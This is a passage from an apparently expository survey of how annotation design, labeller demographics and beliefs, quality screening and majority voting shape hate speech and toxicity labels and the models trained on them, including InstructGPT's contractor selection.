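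*HateDay* (2024) used the prescriptive approach on a large scale. Its 36 labellers, three for each language or country, trained on 100 posts. Each group of three then labelled 20,000 randomly sampled tweets under an extensive guideline. All three labellers agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. But random samples contain few hateful tweets, so much of this agreement would probably have occurred under any guideline.

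The wording of a prescriptive question also affects the labels. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe a 2023 experiment by Balagopalan and others in which some labellers judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Labellers were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features that would break it. Fleisig and colleagues infer that labellers consider the consequences of their answers, such as a penalty for the wearer. If so, a company that asks "Does this post break our rule?" may get fewer positive labels than one that asks about each element of the rule separately.

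Labellers often have to guess at such consequences, because in most projects they are told little about the purpose of the work. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which over two thirds thought that knowing the purpose would help them with confusing tasks.

### Having to choose between hateful and offensive

Davidson and colleagues had workers choose one of three labels (hate speech, offensive or neither), so a worker who found a racist insult both hateful and offensive could record only one of these judgements. If most workers chose "hate speech", the tweet fell outside the offensive category. A classifier trained on these labels to recognise offensive language would learn to leave out some of the worst insults.

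Exclusive categories also split votes. A majority of workers labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the vote was unanimous for only 1.3%, so workers disagreed about roughly three quarters of the tweets labelled hateful. If three workers each chose a different label, the project dropped the tweet, even though two of them had found it at least offensive. The format makes the workers' treatment of sexist slurs harder to interpret. They may have considered the slurs not hateful, or both hateful and offensive, and picked the label that seemed to fit better.

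For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Christoph Kern and colleagues collected new labels for 3,000 of these tweets and dropped the rule, which they considered too restrictive. Their guideline included an example of a tweet that was both hateful and offensive. The original labellers had called these tweets offensive 41.7% of the time, and the new labellers did so between 51.6% and 59.0% of the time, depending on the version of the task. The rate for hate speech rose from 25.9% to between 26.8% and 33.5%. One would expect an increase after allowing both answers, but the comparison is not controlled, because the new labellers came from a different platform five years later and read a different guideline.

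Some projects add a "don't know" option. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, notes that this spares labellers from choosing a label they think is wrong, but also lets them avoid deciding whenever they are slightly unsure. The evidence does not yet show whether the option is worth having.

Even changes that keep the same categories can affect the answers. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked people in the United States to rate how offensive some texts were and to identify the emotion in others. Ten people judged each text under each version of the instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. Reversing the order of the answer options significantly changed the distribution of the offensiveness ratings, as did asking people to state their confidence. In the emotion task, asking people to be careful, replacing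 the labels with synonyms and adding typing errors to the labels each had a significant effect.

Other changes made no detectable difference, including a new conjunction in the question and, in the emotion task, an added task definition. With only ten people per text, the study could have missed small effects. Li and colleagues also warn that some labellers may have stopped reading the instructions once they knew the task, which would make wording changes look less important.

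### One screen or two

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested whether the layout of the task affects how often people use the label "hate speech". Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a conference talk on the same project, describe the design. They recruited 1,007 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for research, and had them label 20 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets. The categories were still exclusive, but people reached them in three ways:

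- On a single screen, they chose the best of the three labels.
- In the version that began with hate speech, they said whether the tweet contained any. If they answered no, a second question asked whether it was offensive.
- In the version that began with offensive language, they said whether the tweet was offensive. If they answered yes, a second question asked whether it was hate speech.

Each version also came with and without a "don't know" option. *Annotation Sensitivity* reports the resulting rates. The last column here is the remainder, which includes "neither" and any "don't know" answers.

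| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The answers that became more common were the ones that let people finish labelling a tweet sooner. Hate speech was most common in the version that asked about it first, where a "yes" ended the task for that tweet. In the version that began with offensive language, a "no" ended the task, and the share of tweets labelled as neither was largest. That version also had the lowest rate of "offensive" labels, so asking about a category first did not always make it more common.

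Survey researchers have documented the same behaviour, which they call motivated misreporting, in long questionnaires, where people learn which answers lead to further questions and start to avoid those answers. Motivated misreporting fits the rates well, but other explanations are possible. Someone who dislikes a tweet and sees only a question about hate speech may answer "yes" because it is the first chance to object. The sizes of the differences also depend on which tweets were chosen, because each of the 20 makes up 5% of the labels.

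### Five versions of the same task

Kern and colleagues removed this shortcut in their own experiment. In the four versions that asked about hate speech and offensive language separately, labellers answered both questions about every tweet, whatever their answer to the first. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific in November and December 2022 and randomly assigned each to one of five versions. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets. In every version, each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels for each category.

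| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, with boxes for both categories | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Two rounds, all tweets for hate speech first | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Two rounds, all tweets for offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two existing datasets because the tweets and definitions were the same and random assignment produced groups with similar demographic characteristics. The differences must therefore come from the instrument or from chance. Changing the instrument shifted the rate of hate speech labels by up to 6.7 percentage points and the rate of offensive language labels by up to 7.4. Collecting hate speech labels in a separate first round would produce a quarter more positive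 labels than using a single screen. Kern and colleagues use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of the collection method on both the labels and the trained models.

### What the models learned from each version

Kern and colleagues next trained BERT on the labels from each version separately, with one model for hate speech and another for offensive language. They used 2,250 tweets for training, keeping all three labels for each tweet instead of taking a majority vote, and 750 for testing. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting points and averaged the scores. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases, so guessing scores 50%.

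On test labels from all five versions combined, the models scored between 77.2% and 80.2% for offensive language and between 68.1% and 70.4% for hate speech. The version that used two screens and asked about offensive language first produced the best model for offensive language and the worst for hate speech.

Some versions' test labels were easier or harder for the models in general to predict. The one-screen labels, for example, were unusually hard to predict for offensive language and unusually easy for hate speech. Models did not each do best on test labels from their own version, as they should have if each version had given its model a distinct idea of what counts as hateful or offensive. The instrument therefore affects a model's apparent quality through the test data as well as the training data, and a team could report a better score simply by collecting its test labels with a different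 version of the instrument.

Kern and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between each pair of versions, both in the majority labels and in the predictions of the models trained on them.

| Comparison | Alpha for majority labels | Alpha for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, all pairs of versions | 0.48–0.60 | 0.75–0.84 |
| Offensive language, one screen against the others | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |
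| Offensive language, the other four among themselves | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |

For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed much more than the labels did. A model learns which words usually go with a label across thousands of tweets, so an odd decision about a single tweet has little influence, and training averaged out part of the difference between the versions.

The low agreement between the majority labels also exaggerates the effect of the instrument, because a majority of three is unreliable. Suppose 60% of people would call a tweet hateful. A majority of three people chosen at random would call it hateful about 65% of the time, so two such panels would disagree 46% of the time even if they used the same instrument. Kern and colleagues did not repeat any version with different people, so their data cannot separate this disagreement from the effect of the instrument.

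The results for offensive language are better evidence that the instrument influenced the models. Training left only small differences among the other four versions, but the one-screen model still differed noticeably from them. It is less clear how much this would change a working filter, because Kern and colleagues do not report what share of tweets each model flagged. Those figures would show whether the gaps of up to seven points in the labels carried over to the predictions.

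### Why the layout changes the answers

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out in *Position* that few AI researchers have training in data collection. Survey researchers, however, have studied these effects for decades. One of their main explanations is satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer instead of weighing every option. On the single screen, someone who thought a tweet was both hateful and offensive could tick one box and move on. This would lower both rates, and the single-screen version did have the lowest rate for each category.

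Alternatively, seeing two categories side by side may lead people to exaggerate the difference between them, so that a tweet seems to belong to one or the other. Kern and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. The hate speech box was also always at the top, and they write that they should have included a version with the boxes reversed. A preference for the first box seems unlikely to be the main cause, since it would have raised the rate of hate speech labels. This matters in practice because they suspect that most projects use a single screen, which takes fewer clicks.

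In the two-round versions, people answered one question for all their tweets and then went through them again with the other question. They called 59.0% of the tweets offensive when that question came in the first round, but 54.4% when it came in the second. For hate speech, the rates were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that labellers gave poorer answers in the second round because they were bored or tired, but did not test this. A tweet may also seem less shocking on a second reading.

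### Earlier texts and tired labellers

The order of the texts can matter more than the order of the questions. In the project with 20 tweets, Eckman and colleagues found that people labelled a set of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but 33% after more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, because people judge each item against those they have just seen. The opposite, in which a judgement moves towards the previous item, is called assimilation.

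A labeller for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they would have after more objective ones. This contrast effect is one person's impression, but the dataset's creators think such effects may partly explain why their labellers' scores differed, since each labeller saw the texts in a different random order.

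Contrast effects are a particular risk in active learning, where a model selects the texts for people to label next, usually those expected to improve it most. Beck warns that this ordering could introduce bias, which developers have to weigh against the money active learning saves.

People's labels also change as they work through a task. Beck summarises a 2024 study, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, in which labellers became less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as they labelled more of them. The effect was small but statistically significant. If tiredness is the cause, it pushes labels in one direction as well as adding the temporary noise that Chew and colleagues attribute to it.

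*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in the sequence of labels. It measured how many times in a row, on average, each of three labellers gave the same label. This average rose from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, although the trend was weak for one labeller. For the other two, runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was also falling most steeply. The paper interprets this as labelling on autopilot. Runs would also lengthen if one sentiment became more common in the later texts, but that alone would not explain the fall in agreement.

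In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) repeat the usual advice to give each labeller the texts in a different random order, so that no text always follows a very hateful one or comes at the end of a session. Randomising spreads the effect of fatigue evenly over the texts but does not remove it. If most people flag less as they tire, the overall rate of hate speech in the dataset will still be too low.

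Projects can measure whether a labeller's standards change during the work by showing them some texts twice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical habits in research papers, five people judged whether passages annoyed them. In each batch, 40 passages from early in a person's sequence appeared again later under new identifiers, mixed in with new passages. The reader, passage and question stay the same, so a consistent shift between the first and second labels would point to a change in the reader's standards.

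## Who the labellers are and what they believe

In the experiments on wording and layout, random assignment made the groups of labellers alike. Researchers can't randomly assign a labeller's race, education or politics, so they can only compare the labels that different people give to the same texts. A gap between younger and older labellers, for example, may come from some difference other than age.

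Under the weighted-pool formula, if one group flags a text as toxic 20 percentage points more often than another, raising the first group's share of the pool from a quarter to three quarters adds 10 points to the rate of "toxic" labels. The larger the gap between groups, the more the pool's make-up matters, but researchers disagree about how large these gaps are.

### Beliefs and the ratings of 15 posts

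Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether people's beliefs are related to what they find toxic. They recruited 641 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. They used a preliminary survey to find Black and conservative participants, because workers on the platform are mostly white and tend to be liberal. Even so, 85% of the final group were white and 59% were liberal.

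Every participant rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism on a five-point scale. Five were anti-Black, including a question about why there is no white history month. Five were in AAE and contained no swearing, and five contained swear words but no reference to any social group. Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. One set of questions, the Modern Racism Scale, measures racist beliefs by asking how far people agree, for instance, that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

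The table gives the correlations between people's attitudes and their average ratings of the five anti-Black posts. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Attitude | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
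| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |

Based on squared correlations, racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between people in racism ratings, and political leaning for about a fifth. Participants' race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 on average and white participants at 3.59, and the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

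These are strong relationships for this kind of research, but the study's design made strong relationships more likely. Some of the posts express the same opinions that the racism scale measures, so people who agree with the scale's statements would be unlikely to object to those posts. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, and some may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings. Racist beliefs and conservative politics were correlated at 0.70, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

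The direction reversed for posts in African American English (AAE). People with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (correlation 0.09), as did conservatives (0.08), though the result for conservatives just missed statistical significance. No attitude was significantly correlated with how offensive people found AAE. Black and white participants did not differ either, contrary to what Sap and colleagues expected. Traditionalists (0.25) and conservatives (0.17) found swearing more offensive than other people did.

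### More posts and fewer people

A second study by Sap and colleagues was closer to an ordinary labelling project. This time 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. To save time, the researchers measured each attitude with a single question.

The links for anti-Black posts were much weaker. Racist beliefs had regression coefficients of −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism, and political leaning no longer had a significant effect. These coefficients are not exactly comparable with the earlier correlations. Some weakening was likely anyway, because a rating of one post is noisier than an average of five, and one question measures a belief less accurately than a full scale.

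For AAE posts, the links were clearer in the second study, where conservatives rated them as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21). But these posts, unlike those in the first study, could contain swear words and slurs. Conservatives had also objected more to swearing in posts that were not in AAE, so their ratings in the second study may partly reflect a reaction to vulgarity rather than to the dialect.

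### Whose ratings Perspective's scores resemble

Sap and colleagues also examined Perspective API, a widely used Google service that scores texts for toxicity. In October 2021 they collected its scores for the 571 posts. For each attitude scale, they divided the labellers into those above and below the average and compared how closely the scores followed each group's ratings.

For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people with fewer. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English (AAE), the scores correlated more strongly with women's racism ratings than with men's, and more strongly with the ratings of people who care about "correct" English than with those of people who don't. They also correlated slightly more strongly with white labellers'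 ratings than with Black labellers', but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.07).

Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study, and it is weak evidence that the service took one side. About four of their 80 comparisons would be significant by chance, although 13 were. A higher correlation also means only that two sets of ratings put the posts in a more similar order, so it doesn't establish the researchers' suggestion that Perspective scored anti-Black posts too low. The study also doesn't identify who labelled the service's training data, so it can't show that the resemblance comes from them.

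Later versions of Perspective may have behaved differently, but it will soon be impossible to test them. According to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw, the Google unit responsible for Perspective, will close it after 31 December 2026 and won't directly help users move to another service.

### From groups of labellers to classifiers

In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (2020), Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh tested whether differences between groups of labellers carry over to classifiers. They changed only the labels, using Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had judged for personal attacks.

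For each characteristic, such as age, the researchers selected comments that at least six people from each of two groups had labelled. They used the same comments in three datasets, one with labels from six members of the first group, one with labels from six members of the second, and one with labels from three members of each. They trained 20 classifiers on each dataset using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and redrew the labellers each time. The table gives the average F1 scores.

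| Who labelled the training data | Tested on own group's labels | Tested on other group's labels | Tested on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.768 | 0.764 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
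| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.839 |

First language, age and education made a detectable difference on the mixed labels, but gender did not. The largest gap, between native and non-native speakers, was about five points.

For language, age and education, one group's classifier predicted both groups' labels better than the other group's classifier did. If the groups differed only in their standards, each classifier should have done better on its own group's labels. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels caught more attacks, with little difference in false alarms. Al Kuwatly and colleagues infer that non-native speakers miss some attacks that native speakers recognise, so this gap may partly reflect skill in English. Skill is a less obvious explanation for the education gap, since classifiers trained on less educated people's labels were more sensitive.

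The experiment shows that the make-up of a labeller pool can affect a trained model, but it doesn't show that the same groups would differ in another crowd. All 20 classifiers were trained on labels from the same crowd workers, so the statistical test shows only how stable the gap is within that crowd.

### Background in four kinds of task

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) looked beyond toxicity. They built POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels from 1,484 people recruited through Prolific to match the US population by sex, age and race. Each person did one of four tasks.

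| Task | People | Main differences by background |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how offensive Reddit comments are, from 1 to 5 | 262 | Black participants 0.29 points above white ones; ages 60–64 0.31 points above the youngest group |
| Rating how polite emails are, from 1 to 5 | 506 | Older groups 0.08 to 0.31 points above the youngest; people with a college degree 0.15 points below those with only high school |
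| Answering questions about a passage | 459 | People with a graduate degree 6 F1 points above those with only high school; ages 50–54 12 points above the youngest group |
| Rewriting emails to be more polite | 257 | No analysis by background |

Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between men and women in how offensive they rated the comments. Their politeness ratings did differ, but by only 0.04 points. Accuracy on the question-answering task also varied by race, which is more surprising because the task has right answers. Pei and Jurgens connect this variation with unequal education and economic opportunity in the United States.

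The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project. White participants' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, while Black and Asian participants' averages correlated at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens conclude that the original labellers were probably white. But each comment received only 8.7 new ratings on average, mostly from white people, so the averages for the smaller groups often rested on one or two ratings. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, and would correlate less well with the old scores even if all the groups had the same views.

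The offensiveness results have a more serious problem. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis in *Who and What?* and found that every significant effect of background disappeared once they allowed for some people being stricter than others. Pei and Jurgens had allowed for differences in offensiveness between comments but not for differences in strictness between people, so their analysis treated 50 ratings by one strict person much like ratings by 50 different people.

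The estimated differences hardly changed. Black participants still rated comments about 0.19 points higher than Asian participants, the comparison group, but the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The gap is therefore real among these 262 people but may not exist in the wider population. The politeness and question-answering analyses used the same method, so their results may also be less certain than they appear.

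### How much variation background explains

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) attribute about 8% of the variance in sexism labels to demographics. They analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each judged by six people from a pool spanning 45 countries. Their statistical model gave separate variances for tweets, individual labellers and languages and, like other models of its type, assumed a fixed amount of random variation (π²/3, or about 3.29).

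| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Individual labellers | 5.54 | 13% |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Fixed random variation | 3.29 | 8% |

Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 92.3% of the variance mainly to the tweets, and the rest to demographics and residual error. But the 92.3% is the sum of the first three rows of their table, which include differences between individual labellers. The remaining 8% is a fixed amount of random variation that would be there whatever the labellers' backgrounds, so it is not an estimate of how much demographics matter.

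The same analysis found some large differences between groups. Black labellers had 5.5 times the odds of white labellers of calling a tweet sexist, and labellers in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. Together, these effects give a Black labeller in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a white labeller in Europe. Multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises the chance of the label from 50% to 85% for a borderline tweet, but only from 0.3% to 1.6% for a tweet that is very unlikely to get it. Since most tweets in the model have a chance near 0% or 100%, background can matter a great deal for borderline tweets and still account for little of the total variation.

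Comparing people who judged the same text gives a better measure of how much labels vary with labellers' demographics. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for three datasets on offensive or unsafe language in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same text in one dataset, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in the third. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups.

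These figures make the gaps between groups seem smaller than they are, because the share of variation depends on the square of the gap. Suppose two groups of equal size label a text, and half of all the labellers flag it. If group membership explains 6.2% of the variation, about 62% of one group and 38% of the other flag the text. Even 1.7% corresponds to about 57% and 43%. In both cases, large panels drawn separately from the two groups would usually reach opposite majority labels. Both gaps are still much smaller than the gap between 80% and 10% in the earlier invented example, where group membership would explain about half of the variation.

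### From group averages to individuals

Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is an error known as the ecological fallacy. If 62% of a group flags a text, anyone who assumes that a particular member will flag it is wrong 38% of the time. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give the example of African American English (AAE). White labellers may be more likely on average to call it toxic, but that does not mean every white labeller is.

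Researchers used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people to test whether group membership helps a model predict individual labels. The basic model had a separate layer for each person, trained on that person's labels. Another version added layers for groups, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a control, the researchers shuffled people between the groups at random. The model predicted labels no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones. For women's labels, F1 was between 62.2 and 62.4 with real groups, shuffled groups or no groups.

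This was a demanding test because the basic model had already learned from each person's own labels, which reflect any influence of that person's background. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested models on people whose ratings were not in the training data. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions received only the text, and others also received the labeller's age, gender, race and education, or an identifying number.

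For labellers whose other labels were in the training data, the demographic details improved predictions a little and the identifying number improved them much more. For new labellers, the details added almost nothing. The small gains for known labellers came mainly from those whose combination of details was unique, so the model had been using the details to recognise individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned little about groups because the group effects in the data were small.

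Small effects can still matter for a dataset, because it combines many people's labels. Wang and colleagues express the expected squared error in predicting the average label of n people as:

expected error = model's own error + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance between individuals that background cannot explain. In one person's data, this variation can hide an improvement in the model. Averaging over 100 people makes the variance a hundred times smaller but does not shrink a systematic difference between groups.

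Wang and colleagues tested this by giving language models posts with and without the labeller's demographic profile. For models prompted without further training, balanced accuracy on individual labels was 58.7% without profiles and 58.8% when the models had to reason about the profile. The correlation with the whole pool's average judgement rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Part of this rise may come from asking the same question with many different profiles, which could make a model's average answer less all-or-nothing even if it learned nothing about the groups.

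### Particular texts, countries and politics

Averages over a whole dataset also hide differences that appear only for certain texts. Sap and colleagues chose posts about race, where one would expect labellers' race and racial attitudes to matter. Goyal and others (2022), cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found that LGBTQ people tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other people did. But *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between labellers, reports that demographics do not consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

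Maurer and colleagues searched four datasets of harmful language for such combinations of person and text. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Averaging over everyone of the same age would largely cancel these opposite effects.

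The researchers tested hundreds of possible effects, and some of those they found may be due to chance. When they split the labellers of D3CODE, a dataset from many countries, into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves was a moral attitude, the importance labellers gave to protecting the vulnerable. In three samples from another dataset, only two characteristics mattered by themselves in every sample: whether the labeller was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. These results are less informative because both questions are close to asking whether the comment is toxic.

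Differences between countries also depend on the text and the person. In one example from Wang and colleagues, most labellers did not find a post offensive, but a Japanese labeller did, probably because it touched on a sensitive part of Japan's history. Maurer and colleagues found that the effect of living in Egypt varied with age and perceived social status. Al Kuwatly and colleagues cite a 2018 study of crowd workers from 50 countries that found highly significant national differences in how people interpreted online hate, but even larger differences between individuals.

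Some national differences in labelling may come from differences in language. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, only 24% of the people labelling English tweets lived in English-speaking countries, while 64% of those labelling Spanish tweets lived in Spanish-speaking countries. The low rate of "sexist" labels from Africa could therefore reflect unfamiliar slang and references as well as different views of sexism.

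Labellers' political views can make them more or less likely to apply a label. In Sap and colleagues' first study, conservatives were less likely to consider anti-Black posts racist. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, Republicans used the label "hate speech" more than other political groups did. The strongest link was between ideology and the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most links with other characteristics were weaker. Those with education, for example, ranged from 0.07 to 0.13. The tests used about 3,000 labelling assignments. If some people completed many of them, the results are less certain than they appear, as in POPQUORN.

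Recruiting by demographic group is an indirect way to balance beliefs. In Sap and colleagues' first study, the correlation between race and racist beliefs was only −0.19, so balancing a similar pool by race would leave its mix of racial attitudes largely unchanged. Political leaning would be a better guide, but Sap and colleagues recommend measuring the relevant attitudes directly, with as few as one question per attitude, and publishing the results with the dataset.

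## Quality checks and majority votes: whose labels survive

Projects commonly filter labels twice before training, so the judgements of a balanced pool of labellers may not reach the model in the same proportions. Quality control removes labels, and sometimes labellers, that the project considers unreliable. Aggregation then combines the remaining labels for each item into one, usually by majority vote. Both steps reduce noise, but they can also remove one side of a genuine disagreement.

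### Quality control as selection

A project can screen applicants by comparing their answers with the designers' own, then keep checking the people it hires with gold questions, whose answers the designers have fixed in advance. Some projects also drop labellers who often disagree with the majority. A wrong answer to an obvious item suggests inattention, but when reasonable people disagree about an item, these checks select labellers who share the designers' or the majority's opinion.

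In the earlier example, group A flags a phrase as toxic 80% of the time and group B flags it 10% of the time. Suppose half the applicants come from each group, so together they would flag it 45% of the time. The test's designers share group A's outlook, and their test passes 90% of group A but only 45% of group B. Two thirds of the people hired will then belong to group A, and the hired pool will flag the phrase 57% of the time. The test has given group A's view more weight in the pool, even though nobody made a mistake.

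OpenAI used a test of this kind to choose about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a project that tuned the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the selection. The researchers measured how often applicants agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also scored the applicants' own answers to sensitive requests from 1 to 7. Because the law prevented OpenAI from hiring by demographic group, they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

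The cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing score of 6, but the team made the final choice by judgement and could still hire someone who fell short. The researchers also wrote the guideline and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledge the result in the paper: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to check whether the model had learned only the first team's preferences. The unscreened labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and the screened ones 72.6%, and both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at similar rates. The test therefore doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform team. But the comparison covers every kind of request, and the selection would matter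 most for sensitive content, which appeared in only about 7% of the requests used to train the reward model. The labellers were also mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

To save money, the project assigned most comparisons to only one person each. Disagreement over these comparisons could not show up, and each label depended entirely on who had received the comparison.

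### What the labellers are for

Whether a project should remove dissenters depends on why it asked people to label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis of preference labelling for chatbots, distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

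| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Designers' answers, or agreement between labellers | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between labellers | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither of these checks | Keep the share who gave each answer |
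| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither of these checks | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a common starting point |

How to treat a dissenting label depends on the labellers' role. If they are there to apply the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule any label they dislike. If they supply evidence about a fact, a lone dissenter has probably made a mistake, but may know something the others don't. In a study of a community's views, the disagreement is part of the finding. If labellers have authority, it depends on their being representative, and removing dissenters makes them unrepresentative.

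Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly an extension of its designers, which makes the 75% cutoff reasonable. The question about cultural groups fits that role less well, since answering it takes knowledge the designers lack. Labellers were also told to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but not whose standard to apply. Coyne contrasts this with a 2022 project at the AI company Anthropic, which let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. The project banned only a few workers, for very poor work.

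Coyne recommends a separate labelling process for each quality a chatbot should have. A company could set the tone to its own taste, consult a community about offensiveness, and let a representative group decide whether the chatbot should take sides in political controversies. Coyne acknowledges that somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts. The representative group would also have to be recruited differently, because contractors who have passed an employer's test have a weak claim to represent the public.

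### What a majority vote does to a divided pool

Suppose many texts contain the phrase that divides groups A and B, and a project draws three labellers at random for each text. If each labeller flags it with probability p, the majority flags it when all three do or when exactly two do:

P(majority flags) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

In the pool that is 75% A, p is 0.625, which gives 0.244 + 0.439, or about 68%. In the pool that is 25% A, p is 0.275, which gives 0.021 + 0.164, or about 19%. The gap between the pools was 35 percentage points for single labels and is 50 points after the vote. It widens further with larger panels:

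| Pool | Single label | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% A | 62.5% | 68% | 72% | 90% |
| 50% A | 45% | 43% | 41% | 31% |
| 25% A | 27.5% | 19% | 13% | 1% |

Majority voting is useful when a question has a right answer. If each labeller is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Voting treats the less common answer as an error, which suits questions about grammar better than questions about whether a text is offensive.

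The two filters can also add to each other's effect. In the earlier example, the screening test raised the flag rate from 45% to 57%, and a majority vote of three would then raise it further, to 60%.

Voting can also make labels inconsistent. In the pool that is 75% A, about a third of the texts containing the phrase would be labelled harmless because of who happened to judge them. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that such contradictions add noise to the training data even when every labeller has been consistent.

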